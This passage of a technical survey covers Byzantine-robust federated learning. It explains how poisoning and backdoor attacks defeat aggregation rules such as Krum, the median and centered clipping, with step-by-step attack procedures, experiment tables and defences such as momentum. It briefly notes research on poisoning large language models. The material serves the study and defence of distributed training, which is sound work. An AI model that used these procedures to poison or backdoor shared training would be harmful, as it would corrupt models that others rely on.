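At ε = 10, the theorem would apply only if honest gradients were at least 10‖v̄‖ apart, but gradients within ‖v̄‖ of their average can be at most 2‖v̄‖ apart. The noise estimate also explains why Krum survived. Even at a minimum of the loss, where the true gradient is zero, the average of 14 noisy gradients is about 0.27 times as long as one worker's noise, so it is rarely below 0.3.

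This attack also weakens with fewer attackers, though less sharply than the attack on the median. With five attackers among 25 workers and ε = 0.5, the same estimate gives a limit of about 0.85 instead of 2.2. Krum would then output the reversed vector only later in training, when the gradient is shorter than the noise.

### The CIFAR-10 experiments

Xie, Koyejo and Gupta trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers and minibatches of 50 images, and averaged each result over ten runs. They began the attack after training had made progress, at epoch 100 in their main illustration. In every round from then on, they replaced the gradients of 12 randomly chosen workers when testing the median and 11 when testing Krum, the most that each rule allows with 25 workers.

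The median failed with ε = 10 and also with ε = 0.1. At ε = 0, when the attackers sent zeros, training stalled. When 12 of 25 values are identical, the median equals that value unless all 13 honest values lie on the same side of it. By sending zeros, the attackers therefore set the output to exactly zero in every coordinate where the honest workers disagree about the sign. For the same reason, ε = 0.1 gives a small reversed step in most coordinates. This explanation is simpler than the one in *Fall of Empires*, which suggests that small values of ε increase the variance of SGD. The median worked well with ε = −10, but this is hardly an attack, since the attackers were sending ten times the correct gradient.

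Earlier experiments had not revealed these weaknesses. Blanchard and colleagues tested Krum against very long reversed gradients, which correspond to a large ε. The wrong labels in Yin and colleagues' experiments probably produced values on both sides of the honest ones, but attackers need to put all their values on one side to move a median.

The attack is now a standard test. In *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD*, the attackers start from an estimate of the true gradient, as in the attack by Baruch and colleagues, but subtract a multiple of the gradient rather than a multiple of the standard deviations. Subtracting 1.1 times the gradient, for example, gives ε = 0.1. In *Byzantine-Robust Muon*, eight of 25 workers used the attack on CIFAR-10. Accuracy was 90.1% when the honest workers held similar mixtures of image classes, but 69.1% when the mixtures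 differed greatly.

### A definition based on direction

Xie, Koyejo and Gupta proposed a new definition of tolerance for distributed synchronous SGD. An aggregation rule is tolerant if

⟨g, E F⟩ ≥ 0,

where E F is its average output under attack. They did not argue that the earlier theorems were wrong, only that a bounded distance is not enough to make training secure.

Their experiments don't contradict those theorems. With n = 25 and f = 11, Krum's theorem requires the gradient to be more than 58 times as long as the noise, but by the noise estimate above, the attack succeeds only when that ratio is below about 3.3. Yin and colleagues' theorem for the median does not cover a network with so many parameters and only 13 honest workers. However, *Fall of Empires* goes too far when it describes both rules as breakable even where the earlier papers' assumptions hold. When Krum's conditions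 hold, its average output has a positive inner product with the gradient.

The requirement on direction was not new either. The angle condition in (α, f)-resilience already required the same inner product to exceed zero by a margin, which is stricter than the new definition, and *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (2018) had built on it. *Fall of Empires* added a low-compute attack for the part of training where Krum and the median can fail this condition, and evidence that the failure is severe.

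The new definition is too weak to replace (α, f)-resilience. It requires no margin above zero and sets no limit on the size of the output. A rule that always outputs zero satisfies it, although a model trained with that rule never learns anything. The median also satisfies it under an attack that makes the median output zero, which the experiments counted as a failure.

No useful rule can satisfy the definition for every gradient, either. In the earlier example of two overlapping bell curves, a tenth of the workers could make a true gradient of +0.14τ look exactly like one of −0.14τ, where τ is the standard deviation of the honest gradients. The server's average output is then the same in both cases, so unless it is zero, it has the wrong sign in one of them. Any guarantee on direction must therefore require the gradient to be long compared with the noise, though the requirement can be weaker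 than Krum's factor of 58.

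## 2020 to 2026: Attacks computed against a known rule, and how realistic they are

Attackers in 2019 chose the strength of their attack, z or ε, in advance, and could easily set it too high or too low for the aggregation rule they faced. Later attackers compute the strength by picking a harmful direction, running the server's rule on their own machines, and searching for the largest push in that direction that the rule will still accept. These attacks did far more damage than the earlier ones, but in many of the experiments the attackers controlled about a fifth of all workers. Researchers still disagree about whether anyone could control that many in a real system.

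### Reversing the model's movement

Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, wrote the attackers' task as an optimization problem. In their setting, each worker sends a locally trained model. Let w be the model that the server would compute in the current round without an attack, and w′ the model it computes under attack. For each parameter j, let sⱼ be 1 if the parameter would rise without an attack and −1 if it would fall. The attackers choose their f models to

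maximize s₁(w₁ − w′₁) + s₂(w₂ − w′₂) + … + s_d(w_d − w′_d).

A term is large when the attack moves its parameter a long way against the direction it would otherwise have taken.

Against Krum, the attackers must get the server to select a forged model. If x is the current model, they send x − λs, which moves every parameter by λ in the wrong direction. This leaves a single unknown:

maximize λ, subject to Krum selecting x − λs.

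As in the 2019 attacks, all f attackers send near-copies of one model to lower their Krum scores. They start with a λ that is certainly too large, run Krum themselves, and halve λ until Krum selects the forged model. With n = 100 and f = 20, each score uses 78 neighbors, and 19 of a forged model's neighbors are near-copies of it. If the honest noise is independent across coordinates, with standard deviation σ, Krum selects a forged vector up to about 1.28√d·σ from the honest average. So the attackers can push every parameter the wrong way by about 1.28σ late in training, when the true gradient is small compared with the noise.

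The best attack against the trimmed mean places all the forged values beyond the honest ones, on the side opposite to the parameter's movement. The server discards the 20 forged values at that end, but it also discards 20 honest values at the other end, which shifts the average of the remaining 60 toward the forged values. If the honest values follow a bell curve, this average is off by 0.42σ. Under the same attack, the median is off by about 0.32σ.

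Fang and colleagues tested the attacks with 100 workers, 20 of them Byzantine. The table shows the share of MNIST test images that a logistic regression model misclassified.

| Rule | No attack | Random values | Wrong labels | New attack, own data only | New attack, full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 14% | 13% | 13% | 72% | 80% |
| Trimmed mean | 12% | 11% | 13% | 23% | 52% |
| Median | 13% | 13% | 15% | 19% | 29% |

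Attackers who see only their own machines' models have to guess s. In a test with a neural network and the trimmed mean, they guessed correctly for 76% of the parameters on average. For the other 24%, their values pushed the model in the direction it should have moved, which helps explain why attackers with full knowledge did more damage. The server would have had trouble noticing either attack, because the training error kept falling until the model converged.

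The attackers also needed to know which aggregation rule the server used. The attack designed for the trimmed mean left Krum's error at 14%, and the one designed for Krum raised the trimmed mean's error only from 12% to 15%.

Fang and colleagues saw no contradiction between their results and the theorems on the median and the trimmed mean. The bounds in those theorems leave out constant factors, so an error a hundred times as large can satisfy the same formula. A simpler explanation is that the theorems do not cover heterogeneous data, and in these experiments half of the images of each digit went to ten of the 100 workers.

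### Attacks without knowledge of the rule

In 2021, a more general method came from Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, in *Manipulating the Byzantine*. All attackers send the same vector m = v̄ + γp, where v̄ is the average of the honest gradients they know, p is a fixed harmful direction and γ is the strength. They choose γ to

maximize ‖v̄ − F(m, …, m, v_{f+1}, …, vₙ)‖,

which is the distance between the server's output and the honest average. For Krum, they look for the largest γ at which it still selects m. Fang and colleagues' halving can stop at little more than half of the largest strength allowed, so Shejwalkar and Houmansadr search upwards again after each success.

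They tried three directions: the reverse of the honest average, the reverse of its signs, and the negative of the honest standard deviations. With Krum on MNIST, reversing the average raised the model's accuracy by 4.7 percentage points, while reversing the signs lowered it by 24.1. The attackers can find the best direction by simulating a smaller system. For example, attackers who control 20 workers can treat them as honest in the simulation and add four malicious ones.

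Attackers who do not know the rule can't run it, so they need another limit on γ. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr proposed two, based on the idea that robust rules discard vectors lying outside the honest group. In both formulas, i and j run over the honest vectors:

- **Min-max:** maximize γ, subject to maxᵢ ‖m − vᵢ‖ ≤ maxᵢ,ⱼ ‖vᵢ − vⱼ‖.
- **Min-sum:** maximize γ, subject to Σᵢ ‖m − vᵢ‖² ≤ maxᵢ Σⱼ ‖vᵢ − vⱼ‖².

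Min-max keeps the forged vector's distance from every honest vector within the largest distance between two honest ones. Min-sum keeps the sum of its squared distances from the honest vectors within the largest such sum for any honest vector. For any point, that sum equals a constant plus (n − f) times the point's squared distance from the honest average, so under min-sum the forged vector can be at most as far from the average as the farthest honest vector. If the honest workers send 1.8, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.1, min-sum allows any value from 1.8 to 2.2 and min-max any value from 1.8 to 2.1.

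Whether min-max is the looser limit, as Shejwalkar and Houmansadr describe it, depends on how the honest vectors are spread. If most of them lie near the average and two lie at distance R on opposite sides of it, min-max allows a malicious vector 1.7R from the average, at right angles to those two. With independent noise in many coordinates, both limits are about √d·σ. Krum would accept 1.27√d·σ in the experiments below, so an attacker who knows that the server uses Krum can go about a quarter farther than either limit allows.

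The experiments used CIFAR-10 and AlexNet, an older convolutional network, with 50 workers, ten of them malicious. Every worker's data came from the same distribution, and the attackers saw only their own machines' gradients. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points. Adaptive federated averaging (AFA) discards vectors that make an unusual angle with a weighted average of them all.

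| Rule | Accuracy without attack | Fang and colleagues, rule known | Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, rule known | Small shifts (2019), rule unknown | Better of min-max and min-sum, rule unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 53.5% | 19.8 | 43.1 | 18.1 | 30.2 |
| Multi-Krum | 67.6% | 11.2 | 35.3 | 19.7 | 31.7 |
| Bulyan | 66.9% | 11.8 | 34.6 | 30.0 | 41.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 67.7% | 12.9 | 45.0 | 19.4 | 38.7 |
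| Median | 65.5% | 12.6 | 39.1 | 19.7 | 39.5 |
| AFA | 66.8% | 6.1 | 46.8 | 5.5 | 22.2 |

Knowing the rule gained attackers 25 points against AFA and 13 against Krum, but only six against the trimmed mean and none against the median. Against Bulyan, attackers did better without knowing the rule, but the attack tailored to Bulyan is probably not the best possible, because it aims only to get the forged vectors through the first stage and largely ignores the second. For most of these rules, a server would therefore gain little by keeping its choice secret.

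### Defenses that had passed earlier tests

AFA was the safest rule in the table against the two older attacks, which each lowered its accuracy by about six points. The new attack lowered it by 47 points, to 20%, the largest drop for any rule. Krum's results on Purchase, a dataset of shopping records in 100 classes, were similarly misleading. The small shifts of 2019 raised its accuracy by 17.7 points, but the attack tailored to Krum lowered it from 62% to about 1%, no better than guessing.

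Shejwalkar and Houmansadr held their own defense, divide-and-conquer (DnC), to the same standard. The server finds the direction in which the received vectors vary most, discards the vectors that lie farthest out along it, and averages the rest. On CIFAR-10 with AlexNet, no attack designed for another rule lowered DnC's accuracy by more than 4.3 points. An attack they designed against DnC itself lowered it by 6.1 points. This attack was the most damaging to DnC in all four tests with identically distributed data, though the losses were small.

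DnC failed on FEMNIST, a dataset of characters handwritten by 3,400 people, where each worker holds one person's writing. Attackers who knew the honest gradients cut accuracy from 86.6% to 7.3%. The honest gradients pointed in many directions, so forged ones did not stand out. Attackers who saw only their own gradients reduced accuracy by at most 12.7 points.

Fang and colleagues also proposed a defense in which the server measures how each received model changes the result on a small validation set and removes the most harmful ones. It brought the trimmed mean's error under their own attack back to 12%, the level without an attack. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr then defeated a version of this defense with a crude attack that sends huge vectors. A robust rule ignores such vectors, so adding or removing one barely changes its output, and the server cannot tell which vectors are harmful. Their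 argument assumes that the server then averages the remaining vectors, but in Fang and colleagues' description the server applies the robust rule again, which should discard the huge vectors.

Each test of this kind measures only how much damage the chosen attacks can do, and later attacks have varied what earlier ones kept fixed. *Denial-of-Service or Fine-Grained Control* (2023) trains a harmful model directly instead of pushing in a fixed direction, and keeps that model close to an honest one. *PoisonedFL* (2024) points out that earlier attackers coordinated within each round but not across rounds. Fang and colleagues' attackers, for example, push against the direction the model would have moved in the current round, so their pushes can partly cancel out over time. *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) introduces Trapsetter, an attack that lowered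 accuracy 8–10% more than the best earlier ones.

### Attackers who see less

More recent work assumes less knowledge on the attacker's part. *Stealth by Conformity* (McGaughey, Martínez del Rincón and Alouani, 2025) describes an attacker that knows neither the rule nor the honest updates, but learns from the model the server sends out each round. To plant a backdoor, the attacker first trains several models of its own, some with the backdoor and some without, to learn what a backdoored model's outputs look like. It then checks each new shared model for signs that the server accepted its last update. If it finds none, it makes the next update more like an honest one, and if it finds some, it strengthens the backdoor.

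Across two datasets and nine robust rules, this raised the backdoor's success rate by 47% on average. The server can't easily withhold the feedback, because workers need the current model to train it.

Subramanian, Khan and Islam (2026), in *Bypassing Krum*, design a backdoor attack to make Krum select a malicious update. Their attackers know that the server uses Krum but cannot see the honest updates, so they train several clean models on their own data as stand-ins. They train a backdoor into another model, then move it towards the densest part of the stand-ins, where Krum scores are lowest. In the tests, three of the ten workers in each round were malicious, within the limit of Krum's theorem. The backdoor worked on 100% of inputs with the trigger, and accuracy on ordinary inputs was 91.8%. An older attack that limits the length and direction of its updates succeeded on 76% of inputs with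 the trigger and reduced ordinary accuracy to 71.3%. Under Multi-Krum, however, the older attack already succeeded on 99.5%, so the new method added almost nothing.

All the attacks described so far also let the malicious workers coordinate. In *XFED*, Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) present an attack in which these workers exchange nothing during training. Each one computes an honest update from its own data and adds a perturbation whose direction is fixed in advance and whose size it estimates from the sequence of shared models it has received. In tests on six datasets, the attack got past eight defenses and did more damage than six earlier attacks.

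Working alone weakens an attack on Krum in particular, because the forged updates contain each device's own noise and are no longer near-copies that lower one another's scores. If the noise is independent across coordinates and all workers have similar data, any sizeable push gives a forged update a worse score than an honest one. Heterogeneous data allow a larger push, since honest scores also vary.

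By contrast, Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) assumed in *Hammer and Anvil* that the attacker knows the rule, its settings and all honest updates in each round. They designed backdoor attacks against 13 defenses in systems with 20 workers. They broke every defense with at most four malicious workers, and some with only one. For comparison, Krum's theorem allows up to eight malicious workers among 20.

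Their explanation depends on how far a malicious update lies from the honest ones. Robust rules stop large deviations, but any rule that lets the model learn must let small ones through. A server can remove a weak backdoor by training the finished model a little further on clean data, but a strong one survives unless the extra training is heavy enough to damage the model. An attacker facing only one of these defenses can choose a deviation that the defense misses. Fenaux and colleagues therefore combine the two, and three of their combinations withstood every attack they tried, with up to eight malicious workers. They only conjecture that no deviation escapes both defenses, and the server needs a small clean dataset of its own.

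### How many devices could an attacker control?

A few months after publishing min-max and min-sum, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr wrote *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021) with two colleagues at Google. The paper argued that published attacks assume far too many malicious workers. Google uses federated learning in its Gboard phone keyboard, which has about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of them would control 250 million phones.

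An attacker who wants to send forged updates has to control each device without being noticed. One way is to buy phones for about $25 each and modify them. At that price, controlling 25% of Gboard's installations would cost over $6 billion, and 0.01% would cost $2.5 million. The attacker would also need engineers to keep up with changes in the app. Someone with that many devices could make more money from bank fraud or ransomware. An insider who could reach a tenth of all users could probably also take over the server, which no aggregation rule protects against.

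Shejwalkar and colleagues consider 0.01% of clients a plausible upper limit for attackers who forge updates, and 0.1% for those who only tamper with the data on devices. Earlier work had assumed 20–50%.

They then tested four rules on three datasets, using older attacks and stronger new ones. With plain averaging, forged updates from 0.01% of workers lowered the best accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 86.6% to 82.9%. The reported loss on FEMNIST is ten points in the paper's introduction but about two in its results section. They concluded that averaging is much safer in practice than researchers had believed.

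This conclusion depends heavily on how many workers the server selects per round, which was 25 to 50 in the experiments. If 0.01% of workers are malicious and the server picks 50 at random, only about one round in 200 includes a malicious worker. According to the paper, though, real systems may select up to 5,000. At that size, 39% of rounds would include at least one malicious worker, and one is enough to ruin an averaged model. The accuracy figures do not fully reflect this damage because they are for the best model from any round, even if an attacker ruined it later.

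The result for norm bounding is more convincing. The server shortens every update longer than a limit τ to length τ, then averages the updates. If 0.1% of workers are malicious, their updates contribute on average at most 0.001τ to the result, whatever they send. In most tests with up to 1% malicious workers, norm bounding, Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean all lost less than one point. Norm bounding takes hardly more computation than averaging, while Multi-Krum would need to compute about 12.5 million distances per round for 5,000 workers. But in a run of 5,000 rounds with 0.1% malicious workers, norm bounding lost up to five points and the other two rules lost nothing.

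### Replies to the realism argument

Shejwalkar and colleagues studied only attacks that lower overall accuracy. They left out backdoors, which the attacks on Krum's selection step and those in *Hammer and Anvil* aim to plant. Shejwalkar and colleagues' limits also assume that the operator keeps out fake accounts. They argue that an operator who cannot do so should fix that before using federated learning. *PoisonedFL* relies on fake accounts, which an attacker can run cheaply as simulated phones. Mouri and colleagues object that systems that verify their clients may detect these accounts.

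Mouri and colleagues accept that coordinating 200,000 phones out of a million is impractical, and in *XFED* they propose an attack in which each infected phone acts alone. They suggest that malware could spread through a malicious app or a compromised software update, and cite the Android malware campaigns Triada and Joker as precedents. The attack needs no coordination between phones, but the attacker still has to infect a large share of them, which was the main objection.

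Fenaux and colleagues reject designing defenses for plausible attackers. Like cryptographers, they design for the worst case so that milder cases are covered too. This reasoning is sound for a defense with a proof, but their own combinations are so far supported only by experiments.

The size of the system also matters. In a federation of 20 hospitals, one compromised member is already 5% of the workers, and several of the 13 defenses failed against one. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider this threat unlikely, since such organizations have contracts with each other and professionally maintained software. Their figures support norm bounding as a reasonable choice against general sabotage for a keyboard with a billion users. The figures are much less informative about small federations, where a single break-in can defeat some defenses.

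### Attackers who control only data

Tampering with data is much easier than forging updates because the attacker does not have to break into the training software, but it is also less flexible. Shejwalkar and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs the larger of two numbers. Its gradient with respect to either number is always 0 or 1, so no data can produce another value, whereas a forged update can contain any value.

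Other models lack this protection. Suppose a linear model with parameters θ predicts a·θ for an input a, and the loss is half the squared difference from the target y. The gradient is (a·θ − y)a. An attacker can make it equal any vector g by using the single example a = g, y = g·θ − 1. This works only if the data can take any values and the attacker knows the current θ. Pixels and class labels have fixed ranges, and an attacker who plants the data before training does not know what θ will be.

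In experiments, data poisoning has done little against robust rules. Fang and colleagues took ten days on a graphics card to create 240 harmful examples for a training set of 6,000. These examples raised the error from 10% to 16% when one machine trained on all the data. When spread over 20 of 100 workers, they raised the error by five points with plain averaging but by only one with the trimmed mean or the median. In the same setting, the same group's forged updates raised the trimmed mean's error from 12% to 27%, even without knowledge of the honest workers' data. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that simply limiting how much data each worker may contribute was highly effective against data poisoning.

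These results need not contradict Farhadkhani and colleagues' theorem that invented data can do the same harm as invented gradients. The theorem does not cover most deep networks, and it shows only that suitable data exist, not that an attacker can find them within a limited number of valid images.

Bareilles and colleagues note that attacks through data also work when a single machine does all the training. They cite research in which poisoning a large language model took a near-constant number of samples, regardless of the size of the training set. Where that holds, a small percentage of malicious contributors can still be dangerous, because 0.01% of a billion devices is 100,000 devices.

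## 2020 to 2026: Momentum and clipping

By 2020, most robust rules used only the current round's vectors and returned something near their middle. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2021) showed that both features can keep training from reaching the optimum. Choosing a vector near the middle can fail even when every worker is honest, and a rule that uses only the current round cannot remove a small bias that attackers repeat in every round. The paper proposed that each worker send momentum, a running average of its past gradients, and that the server limit how far any one worker can move the result.

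### Medians that fail without an attacker

As the earlier exponential example showed, the median of skewed data differs from the average no matter how many workers there are. Karimireddy and colleagues give a similar example, in which the values follow the density 3/z⁴ for z above 1. The average is 1.5, but a server that uses the median settles at 1.26. Krum does worse if it is set to tolerate almost half of the workers being Byzantine, settling at about 1.11 because it then looks for the most compact half of the values.

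Honest gradients can also fall into separate groups. Karimireddy and colleagues trained on a version of MNIST in which half of the images showed one digit, a quarter showed a second digit, an eighth showed a third digit, and so on. They shuffled the images among 16 honest workers, each of which computed its gradient from a single image. The median, the geometric median and Krum reached only 75% accuracy, the combined share of the two most common digits. In a typical round, about 12 of the 16 gradients came from those two digits. Because images of the same digit produce similar gradients, the remaining four looked like outliers, and the model never learned the other eight digits.

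In the simplest example, an odd number of workers each send +1 or −1 with equal probability. The average approaches 0 as more workers join, but the median is always +1 or −1. This failure is milder because the median is still right on average. Training can converge, but the result is as noisy as if the server had only one worker.

Larger minibatches reduce all three problems, so Karimireddy and colleagues think these rules may be good enough for standard image recognition with large minibatches. They advise caution with small minibatches, unbalanced datasets and language tasks.

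### Why the server must remember its workers

Even a rule that handles skewed data well cannot stop a bias that attackers repeat in every round, as in the small-shift attack of 2019. Karimireddy and colleagues proved this with a pair of training problems that look the same to the server. For example, take 600 workers, f = 60, and a model with one parameter x:

- **All workers are honest.** Each sends x − 7.75 in one round out of 60, at random, and x in the others. The average gradient is x − 0.13, so the best value of x is 0.13.
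- **Sixty workers are Byzantine.** The 540 honest workers always send x, so the best value is 0. In each round, the attackers draw a random number from the distribution that the count of unusual values has in the honest case, and that many of them send x − 7.75.

In both cases, about ten workers per round send the unusual value, and the attackers practically never need more than 60. A server that doesn't track who sent what receives the same data in both cases, so in one of them its answer is at least 0.065 from the best value. Averaging would be right in the honest case, and the median would be right in the case with attackers.

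In general, suppose the gradient noise has variance σ² and the loss curves upwards at a rate of at least μ in every direction. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that for some such problem the final loss then exceeds the minimum by at least the order of

(f/n) × σ²/μ.

The proof requires f to be at least 4(1 + log t) for t rounds of training. It covers every method whose result would stay the same if the vectors were shuffled among the workers in each round. This includes Krum, Bulyan, the medians and the trimmed mean. It also includes methods in which the server applies momentum to its own combined vector, because that vector contains no record of individual workers.

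A server with such records could easily tell the two cases apart. If all workers are honest, each sends the unusual value about once in 60 rounds. If 60 are Byzantine, they each send it about once in six rounds and the other 540 never send it. This works only if the same workers stay Byzantine throughout. If attackers could control a different set of workers in each round, the lower bound would apply to every method. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering all participants in advance.

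### Adding up each worker's gradients

The method by Allen-Zhu and colleagues, SafeguardSGD, keeps such records directly. In each round, the server does the following:

1. It adds each remaining worker's new gradient to that worker's running sum.
2. It finds a worker whose sum lies within a set threshold of the sums of more than half of all workers, and takes this sum as the reference.
3. It expels every worker whose sum is more than twice the threshold away from the reference.
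4. It averages the gradients of the workers that remain.

The threshold grows with the square root of the number of rounds in the sum, as do the gaps between honest workers' sums. Attackers who stay within it can do little harm. Over 10,000 rounds, their total deviation is at most about 100 times the noise of a single round, or an average bias of about 1% of that noise per round. The server keeps two sums for each worker, one over a short window and one over a long one. In the experiments, the windows covered one and six passes through the data.

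The number of rounds needed for a given accuracy is proportional to (f/n)² + 1/n, up to logarithmic factors. With 100 workers, 10 of them Byzantine, both terms are 0.01, so the attackers only double the number of rounds. The proof assumes that honest gradients always stay within a fixed distance of the true gradient. Karimireddy and colleagues object that this excludes even Gaussian noise, but Allen-Zhu and colleagues note that their results still hold, up to logarithmic factors, if large deviations are sufficiently rare.

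Allen-Zhu and colleagues also designed an attack against their own thresholds. Four of ten workers sent the reversed gradient at 0.6 times its length, just small enough to avoid expulsion. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 91.7% to 89.3%. At 0.7 times the length, the server began to catch the attackers and accuracy recovered. The attack did more harm on CIFAR-100, where accuracy was 60%, compared with 68% under the small-shift attack.

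The server needs a trial run on an honest worker to set the thresholds. If it expels a worker by mistake, it permanently loses that worker's data. To avoid this, it can readmit all workers at the end of each long window, and this version still performed well in a test with the small-shift attack.

### What momentum does to noise

Momentum also gives the server a record of each worker, but the workers keep it themselves. In round t, worker i computes its gradient gᵢ(t) and sends

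mᵢ(t) = (1 − β) gᵢ(t) + β mᵢ(t − 1),

where β is between 0 and 1. A gradient from k rounds ago therefore has the weight (1 − β)βᵏ. If the noise is independent from round to round and has variance σ², the variance of the noise in the momentum approaches

(1 − β)² (1 + β² + β⁴ + …) σ² = σ² (1 − β)/(1 + β).

| β | Noise variance | Standard deviation | Minibatch size with the same effect | Average age of the gradients |
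|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | σ² | σ | unchanged | 0 rounds |
| 0.9 | σ²/19 | 0.23σ | 19 times as large | 9 rounds |
| 0.99 | σ²/199 | 0.07σ | 199 times as large | 99 rounds |

Momentum does not shrink a constant bias, because its weights add up to 1. Suppose attackers have been sending the honest average plus 0.5σ in every coordinate. Once the honest workers use momentum with β = 0.9, this value lies 2.2 standard deviations from their average. With β = 0.99, it lies seven standard deviations away, where a robust rule can easily reject it. Attackers who want to stay hidden at half a standard deviation must reduce the shift to 0.11σ for β = 0.9 or 0.035σ for β = 0.99, and so do less damage.

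Momentum introduces a delay because, as *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication via Double Momentum* points out, it follows an average of past gradients instead of the current one. Applying momentum twice with the same large β roughly halves the variance again, but it also doubles the average age of the gradients. The server must take steps small enough that the true gradient hardly changes over that time.

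Karimireddy and colleagues proved that momentum makes training converge with any aggregation rule whose expected squared error is at most a constant times (f/n)ρ², where ρ² limits the expected squared distance between two honest vectors. After T rounds, the average squared length of the gradient is of the order of

√( (σ²/T) × (1/n + f/n) ),

which approaches zero as training continues. With n = 100 and f = 10, the sum in brackets is 0.11 instead of 0.01, so attackers make training take about 11 times as long. This is worse than the factor of two for SafeguardSGD, but the theorem assumes only that the noise has bounded variance, so it allows honest gradients that are occasionally very large.

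### Centered clipping

Karimireddy and colleagues also proposed an aggregation rule to go with momentum, called centered clipping. Norm bounding, which shortens long updates, measures their length from zero. Centered clipping measures it from a reference point v, normally the combined vector of the previous round:

1. For each worker, the server computes the difference mᵢ − v.
2. If the difference is longer than a radius τ, the server shortens it to length τ.
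3. The server adds the average of all n differences to v.

As a formula, the new vector is

v + (1/n) Σᵢ (mᵢ − v) × min(1, τ/‖mᵢ − v‖).

The server can repeat the procedure from the new vector, although one pass was often enough in the experiments. Computing time grows linearly with n, whereas Krum's grows with n².

In the earlier example with five workers, the honest vectors average (3, 3) and the Byzantine worker sends (88, −62). Suppose v = (2, 2) and τ = 4. The Byzantine vector's difference from v has length 107, and the server shortens it to 4. The server also shortens one honest difference from 4.5 to 4. The output is (3.36, 2.28), which is 0.8 from the honest average, compared with 0.9 for the trimmed mean.

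No worker can move the result by more than τ/n, so a smaller τ gives attackers less influence, but it also cuts off more of what honest workers send. The result is the plain average if τ is larger than every difference. If τ is smaller than every difference, each worker moves the result by the same distance, and repeated passes lead to the geometric median.

The guarantee covers at most 10% Byzantine workers. If m̄ is the average of the honest vectors, v₀ the starting point and vₗ the result after l passes, then

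E‖vₗ − m̄‖² ≤ 3 (9.7f/n)ˡ E‖v₀ − m̄‖² + 4000 (f/n) ρ².

No rule can guarantee an error of a smaller order than (f/n)ρ², but the factor of 4,000 makes this guarantee very weak. If the server picked an honest vector at random, the expected squared error would be about ρ²/2. The guarantee is better than that only if fewer than one worker in 8,000 is Byzantine. Karimireddy and colleagues write that they did not try to optimize the constants.

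Their experiments gave much better results than the bound suggests. They trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers, of which five were Byzantine in most tests and 11 in tests of the reversed-gradient attack from 2019. Momentum generally improved every rule, and centered clipping was the most accurate in almost every test. Centered clipping also worked on the unbalanced version of MNIST. Without momentum, it still lost considerable accuracy under the small-shift attack. The lower bound for methods that keep no records predicts this kind of failure, because the reference point v does not depend on who sent which vector.

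### Momentum with the standard rules

Momentum also works with older rules. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault had already found in experiments that it helps some of them against the 2019 attacks. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) gave a proof. It calls a rule resilient if, for every group of n − f vectors, the distance between the rule's output and the group's average is at most λ times the largest distance between any two vectors in the group. It shows that six rules, including the median, the trimmed mean, the geometric median and a variant of Krum, meet this condition for any f below n/2.

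With any of these rules and enough rounds, training reaches a point where the expected squared gradient is as small as desired. The theorem assumes a smooth loss, unbiased gradients with bounded variance, and honest workers that draw from the same distribution. It does not require the noise condition of Krum's original theorem, because momentum can reduce the noise as far as necessary.

Choosing β is the difficult part of the proof. A larger β brings the honest workers' momentums closer together, which reduces how much attackers can distort the aggregate, but it also moves the momentums further from the current gradient. Farhadkhani and colleagues balance these effects with β = √(1 − 24γL), where L is a bound on how fast the gradient can change as the model's parameters change. The step size γ is proportional to 1/√T, where T is the number of training steps, so β approaches 1 as runs get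 longer.

The predicted training times are still very long. If the server averages the most compact group of n − f vectors, the bound for n = 100 and f = 10 implies, ignoring constants, about 400 times as many rounds as the honest workers would need alone. For the variant of Krum, the factor is over 34,000.

The combination did far better in practice. Farhadkhani and colleagues did 7,560 training runs on three image datasets with four kinds of attack. In the main tests, five workers were Byzantine, out of a total of 15 or 25. With β = 0.99, the resilient rules always came close to the accuracy reached without an attack, whereas the small-shift attack did serious damage when β was 0. Centered clipping was less consistent. Raising β from 0 to 0.99 protected it from small shifts but made it much less accurate when attackers trained on wrong labels. It could do well with β = 0.9. Farhadkhani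 and colleagues also object that the server must know the noise level in advance to choose τ.

The idea has since spread to other training methods. In *Byzantine-Robust Muon*, the server applies a robust rule to the workers' momentums before computing a Muon step. A small enough step lowers the loss whenever the gradient is more than twice as large as the error of the combined momentum.

### An attack on the reference point

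Centered clipping uses a reference point that attackers can calculate by comparing the two latest models, as in the first section's attack on averaging. *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues, 2022) presents an attack that uses this point.

Earlier attackers added their perturbation to the honest average of the current round. Measured from the reference point v, such a vector has two parts: the step from v to the honest average, and the perturbation. If the total is longer than τ, the server shortens both parts, so some of the attacker's limited influence pulls the model in the right direction. An attacker who adds the perturbation to v itself avoids this waste. In the standard version of the new attack, the attackers do the following:

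1. They calculate v from the two latest models.
2. They choose a target, made up of 90% v and 10% the current honest average.
3. They take the vector whose coordinates are all 1 and subtract its component along the target, which leaves a vector at right angles to the target.
4. They scale this vector to length 1, add it to v and send the result.

Because momentum changes slowly, the target does too, and the perturbation points in nearly the same direction each round. The server uses the shifted result as its next reference point, so the error carries over to the next round. Özfatura and colleagues also tried perturbations 10 and 100 times as long. These were about equally effective against centered clipping because the server shortens them to τ. This suggests that the steady direction matters more than avoiding clipping.

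The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 with five Byzantine workers among 25 and data from one distribution. Centered clipping used τ = 1.

| Rule | Attack | β = 0 | β = 0.9 | β = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centered clipping | Small shifts (2019) | 36.9% | 80.1% | 84.6% |
| Centered clipping | New attack | 22.8% | 46.2% | 48.9% |
| Trimmed mean | Small shifts (2019) | 49.6% | 71.8% | 82.9% |
| Trimmed mean | New attack | 60.7% | 61.9% | 65.9% |
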